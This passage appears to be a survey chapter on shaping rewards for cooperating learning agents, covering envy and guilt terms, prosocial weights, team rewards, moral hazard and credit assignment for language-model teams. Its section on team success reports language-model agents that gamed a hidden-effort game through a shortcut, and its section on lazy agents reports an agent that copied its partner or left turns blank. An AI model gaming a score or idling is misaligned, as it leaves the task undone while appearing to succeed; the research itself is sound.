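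In Harvest, guilt in all five agents improved results only slightly. The lead depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy measure of how sustainably an agent is picking. Envy improved results much more, and one envious agent out of five was enough to produce this effect.

The envious agent polices overpicking. Suppose its running sum is 10 below that of a neighbour who has been stripping a patch. With α = 5 in a group of five, this gap lowers its reward by 12.5 per step. Firing the fining beam takes 1 from its reward and puts it 1 further behind anyone else who is ahead, which subtracts another 1.25 for each of them. But the fine takes 50 from the neighbour, which removes the gap of 10 at once. The neighbour learns that overpicking brings fines, but the group loses a large part of the extra apples' value to those fines.

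When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that the penalties act as an early warning while the selfish behaviour is still going on.

Envy led to spite in the trained agents too. In a small test game with two agents in separate rooms, one agent could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it to limit what a richer partner could collect, although they gained no apples themselves.

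A retest in October 2026 supports the finding on guilt more than the one on envy. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained the same kind of learner with a newer algorithm. In five-agent Clean Up, it collected 964 apples per episode, against 248 for selfish agents. In seven-agent Commons Harvest, it averaged −1,935, a loss that only fining can produce, against 211 for selfish agents. The eight runs differed enormously, so a few very bad ones may account for most of the loss. Even so, a designer who adds envy to a game with a fining beam can expect some groups to fine each other endlessly.

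### Prosocial weights in stag hunts

A prosocial weight, which ignores who is ahead, helps in games where the agents prefer the same outcome but each risks a low reward by acting toward it alone. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt or forage. Hunting together gives the highest reward, foraging gives a safe reward whatever the other agent does, and hunting alone gives a low reward.

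Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − w) · rᵢ + w · rⱼ

Their "fully prosocial" agent has w = 0.5, so it counts the other's payoff as much as its own. This is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 1, apart from the scale of the reward.

They gave each agent 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. If that payoff is −2, a selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging. It therefore hunts only if p is at least 0.75. A fully prosocial agent averages the two agents' payoffs, which gives 2 if both hunt, 1 if both forage and −0.5 if only one hunts. It hunts if p is at least 0.375. Many pairs that start with moderate doubts about each other will therefore end up hunting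 if they are prosocial and foraging if they are selfish.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version of this result for two agents. The range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows with either agent's w, and if w is high enough in just one of them, joint hunting is the only stable result. A designer who controls only one agent can still benefit, because the partner learns that hunting with a reliable hunter is worthwhile. In Cleanup, by contrast, other agents exploit a lone guilty agent.

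The result weakens in larger groups. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the project's success depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

The effect of making one agent prosocial also depends on exploration. In a grid game where waiting for plants to ripen rewarded both players, agents acting at random often found ripe plants, and one prosocial agent was enough to help. In another grid game, a stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone early in training. Even a prosocial agent then learned to avoid the stag, so having one made little difference.

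Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe three drawbacks of prosocial agents. In a true social dilemma, the partner can exploit a prosocial agent. When an agent has little effect on the others, their payoffs only add noise to its objective, as a team reward does in the separate orchards. If the partner doesn't adapt, the agent does better by staying selfish. They recommend keeping w at or below 0.5, so that the agent gives up its own payoff only when the total rises.

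### Target angles

The target angle that Guo and colleagues used, called social value orientation, comes from *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020). McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied. The equality scores run from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

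| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch, total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Aiming for equal shares achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so agents that each earn very little can meet a 45-degree target just as well as agents that each earn a lot.

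Uniform altruists did better in total but divided the result very unequally. Most agents in these populations specialised in helping and a few in collecting, because some agents have to take the apples even when all of them prefer that others receive them.

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn more general policies. In these populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and they went to the river while there were still apples to pick instead of waiting for the orchard to empty. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target, because the study had no uniform population at 75 degrees. At 45 degrees, where it had both kinds, mixing made little difference to the totals. Among the mixed populations with high targets, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median agent's return in HarvestPatch, but the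 effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Uniform altruists suggest that a prosocial term needs something to keep the results from piling up with one agent. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both into one formula. The paper went online only in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference reference and compares itself with methods from that time. For two agents the utility is

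U = (a · Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) · Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls how unequal results are treated. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ reduce the score for unequal results. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, an 8–8 split scores 8, a 10–6 split about 7.8 and a 16–0 split only 0.5, although the average return is 8 in all three.

Here R is the future return, not a running sum of past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples it will soon pick.

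Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With the new utility (a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2), both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Both cleaned in two runs with inequity aversion and in none with a shared reward, where one agent always did all the cleaning. The new utility produced about 310 points per episode, compared with 180 for the shared reward and 140 for inequity aversion.

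Increasing the weight on the partner raised total cleaning, while increasing fairness left the total about the same but divided it more evenly. Both the work and the rewards became very unequal when the weight on the partner was extreme, as in McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations. In Harvest, altruism stopped the agents from stripping the map, while fairness had little effect, but this comparison used a single random seed. Most of the experiments used pairs, so it is unclear how well the formula works in larger groups.

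### Agents that never see each other's rewards

All these formulas require the other agents' rewards. Those are easy to obtain in a simulation, but expecting access to them is unrealistic for, say, cars from different manufacturers. Mohamed and colleagues removed the requirement. During training, each agent has access to the others' observations and actions, but only to its own rewards. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can estimate the reward for an apple it sees a neighbour eat. The estimates replace the true rewards in the running sums.

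The method has two variants. The first adds concern for others to the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did. An optional look-ahead also adds the future return that the agent would expect in the other's position. The second variant leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the policy update. The agent uses its own reward model and value estimates to score how much better than expected things went for the others, then adds that score to its own advantage. This makes actions that coincide with good results for others more likely.

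Mohamed and colleagues tested both in three games. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before those at the door can leave and gain 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest had seven. The figures are averages over eight runs.

| Concern and source of information | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
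|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Inequity averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Prosocial, own reward model, in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity averse, own reward model, in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

The agents learned to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In Clean Up, prosocial agents that were given the true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents, which used their own reward models, each took about a fifth of the apples.

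In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents with their own reward models had the look-ahead, and those with true rewards did not. The look-ahead roughly doubled the total, so without it the agents with their own reward models would probably have fallen behind the others. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents do better when they know less. The look-ahead helps because a running sum makes an agent that has just cleaned look poor, even when apples are about to grow for it. An agent penalized for being ahead of others then stops eating for no good reason.

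Each variant suits a different kind of concern. In the policy update, inequity aversion only shifts weight between the agents' scores, so an agent is never penalized for being ahead, and agents trained this way never escaped in Escape Room. The prosocial version works there. However, it averages over all the other agents, so each one counts for less as the group grows, and with twelve agents it failed completely in Escape Room.

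The method falls short in Commons Harvest, where prosocial agents produced more with the true rewards than with estimated ones. The fines of 50 dominate what the reward model learns, so its estimates for apples are less accurate. The method also works poorly when agents see only a small window around themselves. In Clean Up, the total then fell to zero with inequity aversion in the reward. The reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead got positions wrong when working from another agent's partial view. The version with prosociality in the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples.

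If agents value things differently, the estimate is what the observer would have earned, not what the other agent earned. Mohamed and colleagues tested this case by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents. Returns were still more even than with true rewards. But agents that could see the true values also ignored the difference, so the test doesn't show whether the method would mislead agents that took the difference into account. The method still requires access to every agent's observations and actions during training, which separate companies may be no more willing to share than rewards.

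### Fine-tuning language models towards a stated preference

A language model can learn a preference from worked examples, without any reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first posted in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues chose a utility function, computed the best strategy under it for many versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and wrote out the reasoning that leads to each answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 400 such examples per preference.

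One version was meant to maximise its own payoff. The other was meant to be "moral" in a sense taken from Kant, giving half its weight to its actual payoff and half to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. The weight on this hypothetical payoff is κ. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and −1, an agent with κ above 0.5 cooperates whatever the other player does. It does so without caring about the other player's payoff, since both parts of its utility count only its own.

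Lu and colleagues then estimated envy, guilt and κ from the models' choices in that game and two others, a trust game and an ultimatum game.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| People in the same games | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

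Fine-tuning moved most of the weights toward their targets, but not all the way. The self-interested version still showed a clear amount of guilt, and its κ moved away from the target.

The agent also made choices that contradicted its own estimates. In one game, it estimated that the other player would cooperate 50 per cent of the time if it cooperated first and 47 per cent if it defected first. By these estimates, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50, yet it cooperated in every session. Lu and colleagues suspect that this was caused by their training set, which included many games where cooperating first was the right answer because those games best distinguished one preference from another.

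Describing the preference in the prompt worked less well. The models still cooperated a lot under both descriptions and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. More detailed prompts might do better, but Lu and colleagues did not pursue them, arguing that such prompts would amount to dictating decisions case by case.

A designer could generate examples from the Fehr–Schmidt formula in the same way, with any α and β. Lu and colleagues did not try this, and they did not train their models with a reward after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples only changes an agent's starting point, so the objective in any later training would still need to include the preference.

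### Payoffs or rewards

Under a pure team reward, as in the two orchards, α and β have an effect only if the agents compare payoffs. This could do harm in Cleanup. If two agents clean while three eat and everyone shares the harvest, guilt over their higher payoffs would push the eaters to leave apples on the ground, even though that would lower the cleaners' reward.

Fines raise the same question. Hughes and colleagues include them in the running sums, so firing the beam relieves envy immediately. If the sums counted only apples, a fine would not itself narrow the gap, and the policing in Harvest might never develop, because the envious agent would have to discover that fined neighbours pick less later.

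### Comparing before or after normalisation

Comparisons of raw payoffs mislead when agents have different opportunities. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, the second of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they serve 1 and 6 years. If the second defects, they serve 3 and 5. Defecting shrinks the gap from 5 years to 2, so envy encourages the defection that the designer wanted to prevent.

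The proposed remedy is to rescale each agent's running sum so that its own lowest value so far becomes 0 and its own highest becomes 1. In the prisoners' case, rescaling each prisoner's sentences the same way puts both at 0.67 when they cooperate, which removes the gap. With this change, groups learned to cooperate faster in versions of the standard dilemmas where agents had unequal opportunities.

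When agents have equal opportunities, the same step can hide an important gap between them. If one agent's running sum has risen to 10 and another's to 1, each is at its own maximum, so both score 1.

Language-model training can cause a similar problem, because group-relative methods normalise rewards over repeated attempts. In the four orchard runs from earlier, A's payoffs average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the designer normalises each agent's payoffs separately before comparing them, the difference between the averages disappears.

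| Run | A picks | B picks | A's lead | A, normalised | B, normalised | A's lead after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A is ahead in every run, but after normalising it is ahead in only one and behind in another. An envious A would receive a penalty in run 2 for trailing an agent it had beaten. The designer can avoid this by computing the envy and guilt terms from the original payoffs, adding them to the reward, and then normalising the total. Even then, a penalty that is identical in every run cancels out when the method subtracts the average.

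Weights also can't be compared directly across scales. Mohamed and colleagues warn that α and β in their policy-update variant apply to standardised scores, so a larger weight there doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference than a smaller weight in the reward.

### The length of the running sum

For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, the total guilt from one more apple is about β/(1 − γλ), ignoring discounting. With β = 0.05, this is 0.25 apples when γλ is 0.8, 0.5 when it is 0.9, 1 when it is 0.95 and 2.5 when it is 0.98. Past 0.95, the agent loses more from guilt than it gains from the apple. Something like this happened in Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up, where agents with the true rewards and a strong guilt weight stopped eating. After tuning, they settled on a β of only 0.03 with both three and seven agents. A designer who lengthens the running sum should therefore lower α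 and β in proportion, or tune them again.

A short sum has the opposite weakness, because old payoffs soon stop counting and an agent that took a large share early on then looks no better off than the others.

Even a long sum restarts with each episode, so it doesn't reflect whether the same agent does the unpleasant job every time. In Escape Room, each successful group in the table left the same agents at the lever episode after episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger that tracks each agent's average return across episodes and gives less weight to the gains of an agent that has been ahead. In one five-agent version, the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to about 1.3, but the total fell from 17 to about 13. The agents now shared the lever, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so too few or too many often pulled it.

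## Setting a team reward and how much of it agents share

A designer can also make agents take account of each other by sharing reward among them, without adding terms for envy, guilt or goodwill. Under a pure team reward, an action raises an agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's total. But if an agent's effort carries a penalty that it alone bears, the agent receives only a fraction of what that effort adds to the team's reward. Sharing also makes credit assignment harder. The designer therefore has to decide how much reward to share and how to work out what each agent contributed.

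### Costs that fall on one agent

Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after Bengt Holmström's work. An employer sees what a team produces but not who worked. Suppose a team has four workers, and an hour's work by any of them adds 12 units of output and takes effort that the worker values at 5 units. The hour is worth working because it produces a net gain of 7. But if the four split the output equally, the worker gets only 3 of the added 12 units, which is less than the effort is worth. The worker does better by free riding, which means staying idle and still taking a share of what the others produce.

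No other way of dividing the output helps. All four will keep working only if each loses at least 5 in pay when output falls by the amount one worker produces in an hour. Nobody knows who stayed idle, so all four must take the pay cut at the same time. The cuts add up to at least 20, but output has fallen by only 12.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out Holmström's general proof, in which effort varies smoothly. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ worker i's effort, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort and pᵢ(x) the worker's pay. Effort is efficient when one more unit of it adds as much to output as it costs, but the worker stops when it adds as much to pay as it costs:

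efficient effort: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

chosen effort: pᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two agree only if pᵢ′(x) = 1, which means every worker would have to receive all of each extra unit of output. If the workers divide exactly what they produce, their shares of an extra unit add up to 1, so two or more workers can't each receive all of it. Border notes that this argument applies only to smooth pay rules, and gives a longer proof for the others, similar to the argument with the four pay cuts.

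A bonus that leaves some output undistributed does work. In the example, the employer could pay each worker 6 if output reaches 48, and nothing otherwise. A worker who idles then saves 5 but loses 6. But learning agents would find it hard to discover this bonus. If two workers are idle, neither can earn it by starting to work alone, so workers in an all-idle team have no reason to change.

Better information is another remedy. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) also analysed which kinds of monitoring are worthwhile and concluded that competition among agents is useful only for extracting information.

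A designer of AI agents has an easier problem than the employer, because rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to the output. If every agent receives the full total instead of the average, each hour of work adds 12 to the worker's reward. Deducting the 5 for each hour from the team's total, instead of from the worker's own reward, also works, since each hour then raises the average by (12 − 5)/4. In Cleanup, a pure team reward does this automatically, because the team's total already reflects the apples an agent doesn't pick while it cleans. Free riding remains a danger when a deduction falls on one agent alone, such as a penalty on the tokens it writes or the tools it calls.

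### A hidden-effort game for language models

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's problem into a text game, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by making a query that lowers its own payoff by k and giving up a local task worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

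To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the tested agent queried and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the experiment varied the share of it that went to the tested agent. Querying therefore earns the agent its share minus k, and the local task earns 0.35. An agent that cares only about its own reward should query when

share > 0.35 + k

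At k = 0.10 the agent needs 45 per cent of the prize, so an equal split is enough. At k = 0.20 it needs 55 per cent, so an equal split fails even though the pair would still gain 0.45 from the query.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. Three of the models switched from the local task to querying when their share was close to the predicted boundary. The average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when its share was 0.05 below the boundary and always did when it was 0.05 above.

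Other choices were less selfish. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of the cases where querying lowered its own reward, and Opus in 46.3 per cent, although both could say which action would give them more reward. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. Opus queried in only 14.8 per cent of cases just below the boundary, compared with 46.3 per cent of all cases where querying lowered its reward, so it was not simply weighing its partner's gain against its own loss. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 mostly queried at every share, but more often when its share was high.

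This generosity depended on the setting. In the full game, where the partner was another copy of the model and k was 0.10, Fable 5 queried only 27 per cent of the time and its teams never succeeded. Sol always queried and its teams always succeeded. A designer can't assume that a model that helped at its own expense in one test will do so in another.

Giving the querying agent a larger share of the prize would solve the incentive problem in the scripted game, but the designer would need to know in advance which agent that is. Pooling everything is simpler. If the two agents split the prize, the local reward and the query cost k equally, an agent gains by querying when 0.5 exceeds half of 0.35 + k, which is true when k is below 0.65. Querying stops being worthwhile for the pair at the same value of k.

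### Lazy agents

Agents can stop contributing even when they gain nothing by idling, because they learn little from a shared result about their own part in it. Researchers call these lazy agents. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found one in ReMA, a method for training two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors, the other does the calculations, and every turn of their conversation gets the same credit for the final answer.

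To test how much each message mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and measured how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages mattered. Afterwards, the calculating agent's messages mattered much less, and it often copied the planner or left its turn blank. The pair's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. That drop of three problems could easily be chance, but training should have raised the score.

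Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the method averages the training signal over the turns of a conversation. If one pair reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter conversation gets three times the weight of each turn in the longer one. Conversations with blank or copied replies tend to be shorter, so training favours them. This explanation works only for correct answers. By the same formula, a short conversation that ends in a wrong answer gets a heavier penalty per turn, although the paper states that the penalty is lighter.

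A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent. The full remedy, which reached 78.4 per cent, drops the averaging, gives extra credit to messages that influence the next one, and trains the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when necessary. The method keeps the final result in the reward because a misleading message also influences what follows.

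### Difference rewards

A more direct way to show an agent its own part in the result is to subtract what the team would have achieved without it. With G for the team's result and G₋ᵢ for the result without agent i, the difference reward is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

In the two separate orchards, where A picks 10 apples and B picks 6, A's difference reward is 16 − 6 = 10. This equals A's own payoff, so B's luck doesn't affect it. When agents affect one another, an agent's difference reward is not the same as its own payoff. Suppose A cleans a river while B picks 9 apples and C picks 5. Without A's cleaning, B and C would pick 4 between them. Without B, C would pick 8, and without C, B would pick 11.

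| Agent | Own payoff | Pure team reward (average) | Team total without this agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cleans) | 0 | 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| B (picks) | 9 | 4.7 | 8 | 6 |
| C (picks) | 5 | 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

With an individual reward, A would learn to stop cleaning. The difference reward gives A the most. It gives B and C each less than the number of apples they pick, because the other picker would have picked some of those apples anyway.

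The agents' incentives still match the team's. A's own action doesn't affect the number subtracted from its reward, so any change in A's behaviour changes its difference reward and the team's total by the same amount. Each agent therefore receives the full value of its extra effort, which Holmström's workers could not. The three difference rewards add up to 19, but the team picked only 14 apples, so no employer could pay them out of the harvest.

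Removing an agent is a crude comparison, because the designer usually wants to know whether one action was better than another. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed an alternative in 2001, the aristocrat utility, which *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on. The aristocrat utility is the team's actual result minus the average result it would get if the agent chose again with its usual probabilities and the others' actions stayed the same. If A cleans half the time and picks apples the other half, and the team's total is 14 when A cleans and 6 when it picks, the average is 10. Cleaning then scores +4 and picking scores −4.

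### Credit for messages in language-model teams

Both calculations need results from situations that never happened. In a simulated orchard, the designer can get them by running the game again without A. For teams of language models, such comparisons are recent and still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 and found only one method, C3, that explicitly estimated the value of a single message by comparing it with alternatives.

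*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how C3 goes back to the point just before a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. The credit for a message is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives. Deleting the message instead would take less compute, but the next agent would receive a blank, which it would normally never see. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting error is the same for all the messages an agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't affect which of them looks best, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

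With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A critic, a model trained to predict the final reward, reached 0.29 on the same data. A two-agent team that Chen and colleagues trained with C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with shared credit.

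C3 needs many runs. Eight runs per task, spread over five messages, give fewer than two alternatives per message, so there is nothing to compare. C3 also needs a complete record of everything that affects the later agents. If a message changes an outside website, restoring the text doesn't undo that change. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) shows how misleading a text record can be. In its example, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action, and the reward is always 1. The record is equally consistent with the action raising the reward by half a point on average and with it lowering the reward by the same amount.

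COSAC, which applies to agents that act in a fixed order, avoids the extra runs by fitting a simple model of the team's reward. It uses a regression on one batch of ordinary runs to estimate how much each agent's action adds to that reward. It then samples how the later agents would respond to different actions and scores those continuations with the regression.

Suppose a planner writes a detailed plan half the time and a vague plan the other half. The regression assigns 0.1 to a detailed plan, 0 to a vague one, and 0.6 to working code. The coder produces working code 80 per cent of the time after a detailed plan and 40 per cent after a vague one, so 60 per cent overall. A detailed plan gets 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 for its direct effect and 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12 for its effect on the coder, or 0.17 in total.

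Deshmukh and colleagues compared the methods on a simple artificial task with known rewards, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. The table shows each method's regret, which is how far the team's reward fell short of the best possible during training.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
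| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

Shared credit is good enough for two agents, and even with ten, performance drops less than one might expect. C3 does poorly here because it uses most of its reward evaluations on replays and has few left for training. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, but it means C3 suits tasks where checking an answer takes little compute.

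The gains with language models are less certain. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, COSAC's regret was 17 per cent lower than shared credit's. When the reward counted individual correct answers, COSAC still learned slightly faster, but the team with shared credit finished slightly ahead. In a second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote programs together, and only the final program was scored. COSAC cut regret by 61 per cent over ten tasks, but most of that came from one task, and without it the reduction was 24 per cent. In 22 of the 30 runs the two methods ended with the same reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

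The regression can also miss effects that depend on a combination of actions. In a two-agent game that rewarded only certain pairs of actions, COSAC had higher regret than shared credit (0.144 against 0.104). Deshmukh and colleagues lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084 by adding a term for each pair, but the number of such terms grows quickly with team size.

### Team success without the intended cooperation

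Agents can also score well on a team reward while no longer doing what the designer intended. Malenfant tried to improve play in the hidden-effort game with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

The agents had found a shortcut that made queries and warnings unnecessary. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the new instructions were to avoid it and take the next best. When Malenfant removed the pattern, these instructions succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, and when the unsafe option had the lowest value, they never succeeded. Muse's original instructions succeeded 89.1 and 100 per cent of the time in those two versions.

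Opus also reached 100 per cent in the standard game with each of three separately optimised prompts, so the team's score there could not distinguish them. Two of the prompts used the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's. The third made the agents query every time and kept working in all versions of the game.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, is close to a difference reward for queries. It creates several copies of each case that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It replays each copy with and without the query, and gives credit only if the query improved the result in every copy by more than the penalty for querying. After this training, Muse and Opus queried, warned and used the warnings almost perfectly in all three versions of the game. Smaller open models learned to query but often failed to use what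 they were told.

### How much reward an agent can keep

With better credit assignment, every agent still works for the whole team's result. A designer can also make learning easier by letting agents keep more of their own reward, provided that each agent still gets more reward by cooperating.

Suppose an action changes an agent's own payoff by g and the combined payoff of the others by h. With a retained share of s, the agent's reward changes by

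s · g + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · h

In a public-goods game, each of n agents can put money into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by k (here the multiplier, not the query cost) and divides it equally. An agent that contributes 1 gets back k/n, so g = k/n − 1, and the others together receive h = (n − 1)k/n. Putting these into the formula gives

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s

Contributing therefore pays when s is below k/n. With seven agents and a multiplier of 2, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.286.

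| Retained share s | Change in own reward from contributing 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 |
| 0.29 | about 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.04 |
| 0.14 (pure team reward) | +0.14 |

At 0.25, the agent still gives its own payoff twice the weight of any one teammate's, but the gain from contributing is so small that noise could hide it. A lower share strengthens the incentive to contribute but also increases the noise from other agents.

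Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define the self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains each one's best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and −1, it is two thirds. An agent that keeps a share s and defects on a cooperator receives 5s − (1 − s) = 6s − 1, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when s is below 2/3. The same limit applies against a defector. Willis and colleagues present the sharing as a contract that selfish agents would accept because it leaves them all better off.

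Agents can also give different shares of their rewards to different partners. In some games with many players, well-chosen transfers keep cooperation no harder to achieve than in a small group, but in others the players have to share almost all of their rewards.

### Thresholds in Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Harvest and Cleanup are too complex for a formula to give the threshold, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures it by training agents. The experimenters first trained agents on their individual rewards, adding one player at a time until there were seven. They then lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, in stages, to find the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best. Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the incentive has to be strong enough to change habits the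 agents have already learned.

| Retained share | Commons Harvest, total | Clean Up, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

The threshold lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At a share of 0.29, an agent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as any one neighbour's. Both thresholds are close to that of the public-goods game with a multiplier of 2. The estimates come from five runs per game and a coarse set of shares, so they are approximate.

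In Clean Up, reward sharing changed how the agents divided the work. Before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared and came back only when the apples ran out. With sharing, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

The experimenters then trained new groups, starting from agents that had learned to play alone. Groups trained at the threshold did better in both games than groups with a pure team reward. The suggested reason is that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can learn more about the effects of its own actions and is less likely to become lazy, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately. Groups whose agents kept a share of their own reward slightly above the threshold also learned to cooperate, but more slowly and with a greater risk of getting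 stuck in selfish play.

Idle agents can sometimes help their team. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven collected less in total than one agent did alone, so under a pure team reward all seven would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner.

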